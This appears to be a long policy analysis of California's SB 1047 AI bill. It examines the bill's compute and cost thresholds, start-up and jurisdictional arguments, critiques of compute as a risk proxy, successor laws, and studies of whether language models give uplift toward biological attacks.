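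Developers would also have had to guess how well a model using 10^26 operations would score before comparing their own models with it, because no publicly released model had yet used that many.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, called the clause anti-competitive because a newcomer that matched the big companies with a smaller model would still be subject to the rules. Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, replied that the aim was to make capable models safe, and that 10^26 operations was only the best available proxy for capability. He expected small developers to stay outside the bill "for years", and thought it reasonable to require some reports to the state from any that did build such a model. If the models of 2024 proved harmless, later models that were no more capable could also claim the limited duty exemption.

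That defense is coherent, but it implies that much of the critics' prediction was correct, because small developers would eventually have come under the bill, even if only to claim the exemption.

By June 5 Wiener had replaced the clause with the $100 million cost test. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that he was responding to fears that the bill would catch smaller models over time. Midha repeated those fears on June 19, though he was describing the spring versions of the bill. He argued that models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match the best models of 2024, and that the threshold would therefore "quickly expand" to cover small developers. The June 5 text did not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it was, so better algorithms would have helped developers stay outside the bill.

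### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a training run depends mainly on the chips' speed and rental price. Suppose each GPU, the type of chip most developers use for training, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a standard chip in 2024. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or about 70 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

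In May, Mowshowitz put the cost at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and in July Foley & Lardner put it at approximately $100 million. A small difference in the price of computing could determine whether the bill applied. A run just over 10^26 operations would cost about $104 million at $1.50 an hour and be covered, but at $1.40 it would cost $97 million and fall outside the bill. The bill relied on the developer's own reasonable estimate of the cost.

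The table keeps the same chip speed and changes only the rental price.

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Limit that decides coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4.00 | $278 million | 3.6 × 10^25 | Compute |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | Compute |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | Cost |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | Cost |

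Once an hour of chip time costs less than about $1.44, a developer can use more than 10^26 operations and still spend less than $100 million. The spending threshold then determines whether the bill applies, so each further fall in price lets a company train a larger model without being covered. Faster chips at the same hourly price have the same effect.

The $100 million minimum also limited what an agency could do from 2027. It could have raised the compute threshold to 10^27, exempting models that cost well over $100 million. It could also have lowered the threshold to 10^25, but a model of that size would have stayed outside the bill because it would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognized that the legislature might have to change the $100 million figure if 10^26 operations came to cost less than that and models of that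 size proved dangerous.

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the Frontier Model Division's power to change the thresholds. This was wrong for new models, because the Division could not change the $100 million minimum cost. The firm had a better case about fine-tuning, for which the bill set no minimum cost until August.

Engine (2024), an advocacy group for start-ups, feared that lawmakers would later lower the threshold to reach more companies, as had happened with the federal income tax. Lowering it would have required another law.

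### Did start-ups already spend $100 million?

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that even early-stage AI start-ups had training costs that "routinely exceed this threshold". As evidence, it said that many had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the bill counted only the compute used to train a particular model. A start-up that raises $300 million also has to pay salaries, run experiments and serve customers. If it trains three models for $25 million each, all three are well below the threshold.

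The venture-capital industry's own figures make the word "routinely" hard to defend. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) told the Assembly that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each, for all purposes over more than four years. A few companies raised billions, so the typical start-up raised much less than that.

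Some young companies could have been covered, though. Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, raised $6 billion in May 2024 to compete with the largest developers. Wiener's statement that the bill did not apply to start-ups was therefore true of nearly all of them, but the bill did not exempt start-ups as such. For a start-up above the threshold, the firm's complaint about lawyers and auditors was fair, although Mowshowitz expected compliance costs to be trivial compared with the cost of compute.

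Midha had asked in June whether the $100 million included salaries, data, earlier training runs, human feedback and the cost of a base model. The June 5 text counted the cost of computing power at cloud prices, which left out salaries, data and the wages of people who rate a model's answers. It was less clear about earlier runs. Failed experiments would probably not have counted, but a company that continued training from an older model's weights might have had to add the costs of the two runs together.

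Universities were much further from the limit. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs, running continuously at the speed assumed above, would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations. Academics who only studied someone else's model, or modified it using less compute than the fine-tuning limit, would not have counted as developers under the bill either.

### Fine-tuning and the "three existing models"

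Wiener's July 1 letter described the bill as covering "only models that cost over $100 million to train". Andreessen Horowitz replied that this was incorrect because the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The firm was right on this narrow point. Under the July 3 text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a developer, whatever the cost. At $2 per GPU-hour, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $42 million, and less as prices fell. Wiener had mentioned the fine-tuning rule elsewhere in the same letter.

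The firm then went much further and wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a covered model derivative had no minimum for changes other than fine-tuning. But making a derivative did not make someone a developer, so a start-up that connected a covered model to its customer database would have created a derivative without taking on a developer's duties. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, added in August, removed the valid part of the objection too.

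The letter also contains a technical mistake. After quoting the fine-tuning rule, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that "at least three existing models" already exceeded its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. A footnote names Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4. But the figures for these models are their total training compute, and the rule counted only compute spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The limit for a model trained from scratch was 10^26 operations, and the bill would have covered none of the three. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, used 3.8 × 10^25.

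From this starting point, the firm predicted that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year". It had better grounds for expecting the largest developers to pass 10^26 operations soon, since it cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, compute would rise from Llama 3.1 405B's level to about 1.6 × 10^26 in one year. But that growth came largely from companies spending more, and few start-ups could increase their spending as quickly.

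The firm also invoked Moore's law, the observation that chips keep getting more powerful for about the same money, to argue that the thresholds would soon reach many start-ups. It compared them with American export controls of the 1990s, whose limits for supercomputers would apply to today's smartphones. Limits set only in operations, such as the July fine-tuning limit, do become outdated in this way. The main test also set a minimum cost, so if cheaper computing had put 10^26 operations within a start-up's reach, the resulting model would have cost too little to be covered by the bill.

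### Start-ups that used other companies' models

The bill could have affected start-ups it did not cover. Engine accepted that it would at first have applied to only a handful of developers, but argued that start-ups could be harmed by how those developers responded. For example, a start-up might build software for reading medical records on the best open-weight model. If that model's developer decided that publishing its next model in California was too risky, the start-up would have to keep using an aging model or buy access to a closed one, which may cost more and which it could not alter as freely. Engine added that competition among many model developers benefits start-ups by keeping prices down and quality up, and that rules discouraging new developers would weaken that competition.

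This was the opponents' best argument about start-ups, because it works even if every start-up falls below the thresholds. But it depends on a prediction about how much the bill would have discouraged open release. The risk was real, because a company would have had to consider what strangers might do with modified copies of its model. However, the bill would have discouraged the release of only the most expensive models. It would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models when Engine wrote in August, and falling prices would have let developers release better models that were also not covered.

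Engine weakened its letter by objecting to a pre-training safety determination that the committee had removed in June. NVCA did the same that day, quoting the old duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* claimed that the bill "discriminates against AI startup developers" because it held original models to stricter standards than derivatives, and said that large companies favored derivatives. In practice, start-ups are the ones that most often adapt other people's models, and the bill did not cover them when they did so on a modest scale.

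About 140 AI start-ups signed Y Combinator's letter against the bill in June, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). The signatures are good evidence that many founders feared the bill, but they do not show how many of the start-ups it would have affected.

The committee's June version required developers who sold access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices and avoid anti-competitive conduct. This rule might have helped start-ups by offsetting part of the harm Engine described, but the California Legislature's enrolled version does not include it.

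### Could a company escape by leaving California?

Y Combinator wrote that companies outside California would be "free from this burden as written", giving those in the state a "massive incentive" to leave. Wiener replied on July 1 that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work". Andreessen Horowitz then checked the text and found nothing that required a developer to do business in California, deal with Californians or have any other connection with the state.

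The firm was right about the wording. California's main privacy law expressly applies to companies that do business in the state, and SB 1047 had no equivalent clause. Wiener nevertheless repeated his description to Lofgren on August 11. Legislators could have settled the matter with one sentence in the August amendments, but the enrolled version still lacked the clause.

Even without that clause, a company could not necessarily have escaped the bill by moving. Courts generally presume that a state law governs conduct inside the state, so they would have had to decide which conduct SB 1047 regulated. Some duties applied before training and others before release. If a company trained a model in Texas and sold access to it in San Francisco, a court might have doubted that California could regulate the training, but the sale would have taken place partly in California. Foley & Lardner read the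 July 3 text as covering companies that trained or provided covered models in the state. On that reading, moving its headquarters would have achieved little for a company that kept its Californian customers.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden trade between states. It cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. The firm relied on the justices' support for limits on state power, but California won the case, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The ruling suggests that California can set conditions for products sold in the state, but it gives less support to rules on how a company in Texas trains a model it never offers to Californians.

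Several opponents predicted that companies would leave California anyway. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned on August 21 that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to go elsewhere (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*). Wiener called this a "tired argument" (Fortune, 2024) and pointed out that similar warnings about the state's privacy law had proved false.

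As evidence, Andreessen Horowitz noted that Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. But companies move for many reasons, and the newspaper headline the firm cited for Hewlett Packard Enterprise attributed the move to saving costs and recruiting talent. The firm's closer comparison was with Apple and Meta, which had said they would keep some AI products out of the European Union because of its rules. If SB 1047 applied according to where a model was sold, a developer would likewise have had to keep its model out of California to avoid the bill. Californian customers, including start-ups, would then have lost access to the model wherever its developer was based.

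## Is training compute a sound measure of a model's danger?

Critics of SB 1047 objected that its threshold of 10^26 training operations measured how much computation went into training a model rather than what the model could do, and Newsom later used this argument in his veto message. They were right that compute is a poor measure of danger. Compute is better for choosing which models to test, which is mostly how the bill used it, but a threshold of 10^26 would still have missed some very capable models.

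### How to count the operations

For each token of training data, the computer multiplies and adds once per weight to make a prediction, which is two operations. It then needs about four more to work out how to adjust that weight. Researchers call the weights parameters, so the rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 operations per parameter per token gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists the same figure, which is a little over a third of the bill's threshold.

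The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The idle parameters add no operations, so the rule uses the 37 billion figure. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold.

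DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, so the model also fell far below the $100 million threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported benchmark scores close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch roughly estimates took more than ten times as much compute to train.

### The case for a compute threshold

SB 1047's first duties applied before training, when a developer can estimate compute but cannot yet measure performance. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler pointed out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that companies make this estimate anyway to plan their budgets.

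Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A company might be able to lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model much less useful. If it cuts compute but keeps the same training method, the model generally becomes less capable overall, and so less dangerous. Outsiders can also check compute, because the owner of a data center can count a customer's chips and hours without seeing the model.

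Dean Ball doubted that such checks would keep working. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he noted that SB 1047 tied data centers' duty to identify their customers to the same threshold. If a developer can split a training run among many data centers, each operator may see too little computing to have to identify the customer. The bill would still have covered the developer, since it counted the whole run, but the state would have depended more on the developer's honesty.

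The most disputed part of the case is the claim that models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. Researchers have found that models' ability to predict text improves in a fairly regular way as training compute increases, a pattern known as scaling laws. Models that predict text better are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if misused. Heim and Koessler accepted that each of these links is loose, and called compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

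The correlation between compute and risk can be much weaker than the correlation at each step between them. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, between compute and predictive performance, between predictive performance and skills, and between skills and risk. If nothing else connected compute with risk, their correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

Supporters of the 10^26 threshold also liked that it was higher than the training compute of any model then in public use. People had used those models for months or years without a catastrophe, so the rules could focus on models nobody had experience with. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in the largest models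 first.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, saw the same fact as a weakness in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote in July, when the July 3 version of SB 1047 was current, but mentioned California only in passing. She dealt mainly with President Biden's executive order on AI, which also used a threshold of 10^26, and the European Union's AI Act, which used 10^25. She complained that no government had explained why it chose its number rather than a larger or smaller one.

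That criticism also applies to SB 1047. The bill's compute threshold marked the limit of existing experience with AI models, and nobody had evidence that models became dangerous at that point.

Hooker's main argument was that developers keep getting more out of the same compute by removing duplicate and low-quality data and finding better training methods. She found that the average score of the best models with no more than 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard of open models rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23 8B, a model from her own lab, easily beat the older BLOOM with only 4.5 percent as many parameters.

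Heim and Koessler replied that better algorithms were ordinary progress and not a way of evading the rules. This is true, but it only addresses deliberate evasion. If a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2027 can do what a model trained with 10^26 could do in 2024, it is just as dangerous, whether or not its developer meant to avoid the threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Heim co-wrote, had already predicted that progress in hardware and software would gradually erode rules based on compute.

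Distillation lets a developer save compute by training a smaller "student" model on examples or answers written by a large existing "teacher" model. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 10^24, only the teacher is above SB 1047's compute threshold, although the student may have learned many of its skills. The bill counted the compute used to train a model and did not mention the compute used to write its training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists distillation among the ways a developer can stay below a threshold.

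Specialized models need less compute than general ones. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. According to Hooker, the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already used about six times that much compute without seeming much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. SB 1047 had no separate threshold for biology, so it avoided this loophole but left out nearly all biological models.

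Hooker also pointed out that two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in risk if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. This is a weaker objection to SB 1047. It made sense for the bill to cover both models, because anyone who obtains the weights can undo the refusal training, and because the bill was meant to make developers show that their safeguards worked.

### Computing when the model answers

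A developer can also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by letting it do more work on each question. The model can write out its reasoning step by step, or produce many answers and pick the best.

Hooker cited research on techniques applied after the main training run, which she said improved performance by "between 5x and 20x". Heim and Koessler, citing the same research, instead described the gains as equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. In their terms, the problem for a threshold is that, at the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26.

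OpenAI released o1, its first model built around long reasoning, in September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that the trend toward using more compute when running a model threatens the whole approach of setting training compute thresholds, because the extra compute could make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it. Counting that compute toward the threshold would not work well either. One customer can run a model for a single answer and another can run the same model for 10,000, so the total depends on the user as well as the model.

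Ord doubted that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its usual computing per answer, since gains tend to level off until researchers find new methods. Heavy computing also costs money for every answer, which matters less to a government than to a lone attacker.

### A first filter

In their paper, Heim and Koessler said Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds were for. They agreed with her that compute should not determine which safety measures a model ultimately needs. They wanted regulators to use it as an "initial filter" to pick out a small number of models. Companies would then test what those models could do.

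The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hooker wanted to replace fixed thresholds with one that moved every year. Regulators would rank models on an index that included compute and tests for particular dangers, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. This would keep up with progress, but a developer could not know before training where its model would rank among a year's releases. The threshold would also select the same share of models every year, whether all were harmless or many were dangerous.

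*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate AI models well. It adds that a mistake does little harm if crossing the threshold only means registering a model, but that substantive limits on how companies may use a model need more careful analysis.

SB 1047's enrolled version fell between these cases. Compute and cost determined which developers had to write a protocol and run tests, and the test results determined whether they could release the model. That fits Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter, but they also wanted companies to be able to drop precautions that proved unnecessary. Under the enrolled version, even if a model passed every test, its developer still needed a yearly audit and a shutdown capability for as long as it used the model. The old limited duty exemption would have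 removed most of these requirements for such a model.

No agency could lower SB 1047's $100 million minimum training cost, so none could have brought a cheaper model like DeepSeek-V3 under the bill, however dangerous it proved to be.

### Which models crossed the line?

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Epoch's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 but only two estimated above 10^26, and it labels one of those estimates speculative. If SB 1047 had become law, its main duties would therefore have applied to very few models in the first half of 2025.

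Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. Epoch estimated it for several models from their benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 6 × 10^25 operations could therefore easily have crossed the bill's threshold of 10^26.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Multiple of SB 1047's threshold | Basis |
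| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.03 | The rule of thumb |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.4 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | Epoch AI, high precision |

The largest models of 2025 were not clearly the best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less compute for the main training run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. Companies were short of chips, and they had found that extra training in reasoning improved a model more efficiently than making it bigger. By contrast, xAI used more data for Grok 4's main training run than any other developer had used, but reviewers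 did not find the model much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

These results support Hooker's argument. They also count against Heim and Koessler's prediction that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. Within about a year of their paper, OpenAI's best model had used less compute in its main training run than its predecessor.

Their advice that regulators count only the main training run became outdated for the same reason. They reasoned that later training usually added about 1 percent more compute, and at most 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. By late 2025, according to Transformer, the cost of later training was becoming comparable to that of the main run. A threshold that excluded later training would have missed a growing share of the total.

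By 2026 the largest models had probably moved well past 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, writing in the summer of 2026 or later, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at probably 1.3 × 10^27 and suggests that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may be similar. The post is an outsider's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, SB 1047 would have covered some of the strongest models of 2026.

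A fixed threshold may also come to cover too many models. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028. The threshold can therefore be too high and too low at once, because better algorithms make the models below it more capable while bigger budgets push a growing number of ordinary models above it. Heim and Koessler recognized this and said it was not obvious which way a threshold should move. SB 1047's minimum cost would have excluded some of these models as computing got cheaper.

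### Dangerous abilities below the line

The clearest test of the critics' argument would be whether a model known to have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could help cause a critical harm. The public evidence comes close to showing this in a few cases but is not conclusive.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as having "high" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definite proof that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5's main training run was below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. But the estimate is rough, and the later training in reasoning could have taken the total above the threshold.

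Biology offers a more direct example of what a small model can do. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that several of the viruses worked. Training the largest Evo model took about 2 × 10^24 operations. The work showed that designing a working virus does not require a giant model. It did not show a hazard of the kind SB 1047 described, because these viruses do not infect people and the developers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

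Some evidence does support compute as a measure of danger. The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models took about 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations at the chip speed used earlier. It stayed below the company's "high" level even in its malicious fine-tuning test.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the hacking scores that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Epoch gave no training compute for GLM-5.3, so the result does not show whether a model below the compute threshold can be dangerous. It does suggest how much warning a threshold can give. If the rules had covered the first model with this level of hacking ability, governments and companies would have had about half a year's warning before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

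### What later laws chose

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating the most advanced models. The group's three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), advised that compute "should not be used alone". Like Heim and Koessler, the report suggested that compute might work best as an easy first filter, and it described compute as perhaps the most attractive of the measures based on what a model costs to build. It recommended that officials be able to change both the threshold and the measure itself.

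The report compared four kinds of threshold: the size of the developer, the cost of the model, the model's test results, and its effect on the world, such as how many people use it. It recommended choosing a threshold that suits the purpose of the rule. For a law against misuse, tests of dangerous skills fit best, but it noted that people did not yet agree on which tests to trust. It also warned that companies may ignore a law if they alone decide whether it applies to them, as had happened in New York. Outsiders can check compute to some extent, which counts in its favor.

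The report wrongly contrasted SB 1047 with rules based on compute. It described the bill's threshold as $100 million in training costs and left out the compute test.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025 (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53.

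| Law | Training compute | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, enrolled version | More than 10^26 operations | Training compute above $100 million |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Training compute above $100 million, or $5 million for a distilled model |
| SB 53, as signed | More than 10^26, including later training | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the full duties |
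| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Yearly revenue above $500 million |

The European Union's compute threshold is the lowest but also the most flexible. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can argue that it does not. Regulators can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results, its number of users and the size of its training data, and a panel of scientists can alert them to such models. SB 1047's enrolled version had none of these corrections. But DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of 10^25 operations, so even the EU's presumption would not have applied to it, and regulators would have had to designate it.

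SB 53 closed one of the gaps that had opened since 2024 by counting the compute used for fine-tuning, reasoning training and other major changes a developer makes to a model after the main training run. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act addressed another by covering distilled models, but only if the teacher model was above the compute threshold and the student model's compute cost more than $5 million.

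The revenue test is harder to reconcile with the experts' advice. Their report had warned against general measures of company size because small companies can build influential and risky models, citing DeepSeek as an example. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train one of the world's largest models while earning less than $500 million a year. Under SB 53, it would have to report serious incidents and publish some information about its model, but would not need the safety framework required of larger developers.

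## Did the models add anything to what a search engine gives?

A compute threshold selects models for testing, but a powerful model creates a new danger only if it lets people do something they could not already do with other tools. For example, a chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia entry on anthrax gives a terrorist no new ability. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from a model "uplift". Several opponents of SB 1047 argued that AI models gave no uplift toward a catastrophe, or that nobody had shown any.

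People who said the models added little to what a search engine gives were largely right about the evidence in 2024. Trials since then have found that models greatly improve people's answers to written biology questions but provide a much smaller, uncertain benefit in the laboratory.

### Databases, libraries and web search

Midha said in June that AI models were "no different than databases" and other tools for human expression. He called the concerns behind the bill "entirely non-existent" and "largely science fiction and theoretical". But he accepted that models might let bad actors increase "the speed and scale of their attacks", which is a kind of uplift.

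His colleague Martin Casado made the argument more carefully on a podcast, Aarthi and Sriram's *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, recorded about a week before the Assembly vote in August. Casado said new rules needed evidence of marginal risk, meaning evidence that AI had changed what people could do compared with "software connected to a network". His example of good evidence was the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and disabled many computers. He said AI had produced no comparable demonstration in four or five years. He also said that Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, thought it was too early for policy because the marginal risk was still a research question.

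Song and 24 co-authors wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which defined marginal risk as the amount by which open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies. The paper's example of an older technology was web search.

After the veto, a16z's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* defined marginal risk differently, as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy. This test is much harder to meet. Suppose 1,000 people can carry out a certain attack, and a model raises the number to 10,000. The marginal risk in Kapoor's sense has grown a great deal, but the attack already existed, so there is no new class of risk.

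### The comparison was already in the bill

Under SB 1047 as introduced in February 2024, a model had a hazardous capability only if it could enable a catastrophe "in a way that would be significantly more difficult to cause without access". A model that only repeated search results did not meet that definition.

In the comments on *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, one person objected that information about radioactive weapons was in California's public libraries and that the hard part was getting the material. Another quoted a clause from the bill and replied that it already excluded such cases.

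The June rewrite removed this wording along with the term "hazardous capability". By July, the definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". The August amendments narrowed that exclusion to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives, according to AGORA's copy of the enrolled version. A result published in a specialist journal may not meet that standard.

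The enrolled version also made the developer's side easier. The July text counted harms that a model "caused or enabled", while the enrolled text required that the model had "materially enabled" them, so a small contribution would no longer have been enough.

A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's guide to the bill proposed a wider exemption that would cover public information and anything a human expert could obtain. That would have removed most of the bill's protection against weapons, because the main concern is a model that gives would-be attackers the expert knowledge they usually lack.

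### What could an "ordinary person" find?

People on the forum LessWrong argued over the new words "ordinary person". A supporter of the bill had written that harm from publicly accessible information did not count. He gave a rough scale of how much a model would have to help for harm to count. If it gave a terrorist the same advice as Google, the developer would not be responsible. If it halved the cost of an attack, the developer was probably still not responsible, because a determined terrorist would have paid double. If it cut the cost to a hundredth, or gave advice that no human expert would agree to give, the harm probably did count.

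A critic replied that this summary left out the ordinary person, who in tort law is assumed to know that ice makes roads slippery but may know very little about computers. A developer could therefore be liable when its model clearly explained specialist information that was already public. The supporter agreed, but said a court would then have to ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, for instance if the attacker could have cheaply hired an unscrupulous expert.

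The critic thought the result was unfair. A brilliant teacher who posts biology lectures on YouTube is not liable if a viewer later makes a weapon, and the critic saw no reason to treat the developer of an equally good model differently. A defender of the bill answered that a model is more like a private tutor, and that the police would closely investigate a tutor whose student made a weapon. He also argued that the critic had misread the clause, which depended on what an ordinary person could access, not what that person already knew. Since smaller models outside the bill could explain almost anything already published, he argued, a covered model would have to do original intellectual work before its developer was at risk.

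The critic was right that some public information fell outside the exclusion, and the defender was right to distinguish knowing information from being able to access it. Neither point settles the hardest case, in which a person describes a failed experiment and the model works out what went wrong. The general principles are in textbooks, but nobody has published an answer about that experiment, so a court would have had to decide whether the information was accessible elsewhere.

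The baseline would also have moved over time. DeepSeek-V3, which used about a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold, would have counted as another source, so anything an ordinary person could learn from it would have been excluded. Each better small model would have raised the amount of help a covered model had to give before the bill applied. But other covered models did not count as sources, so two large developers could not have excused themselves by citing each other's models.

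Legislators chose a different test for SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an exemption for output that is "in substantially the same form as a publicly available source". This test compares the output with the source and does not refer to an ordinary person. A passage quoted from a textbook is exempt, but a personal lesson drawn from scattered papers probably is not.

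### The trials of 2024

Two trials published in January 2024 compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Both concerned biological weapons and measured written work.

In RAND's main comparison, 12 three-person teams each planned a fictional biological attack over seven weeks, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Experts then scored the plans. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly lower and teams with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used ordinary public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

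OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions. Some used only the internet, while others also had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

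Kapoor and colleagues cited both trials in a footnote as evidence that models did not significantly increase access to dangerous information. They added that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

They proposed a method for studying such risks. A researcher first describes the attack and the attacker, then establishes how large the risk already is and what defenses exist. The researcher then asks how much risk open-weight models add, how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on. The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this method and found six incomplete. One of the six, the biosecurity study, had no estimate of the existing risk and no evidence that open-weight models added to it.

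The method did show a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models had made them far easier to produce than Photoshop had. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong. It did not show, by itself, that open-weight models had increased the danger.

### What Lofgren took from this research

Zoe Lofgren cited this paper in her letter of August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) to support her statement that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. That was a fair description of the research. But the paper covered only open-weight models, and its main finding was that existing research was insufficient to characterize their marginal risk. Lofgren went further when she said the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable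 ones such as discrimination and misinformation.

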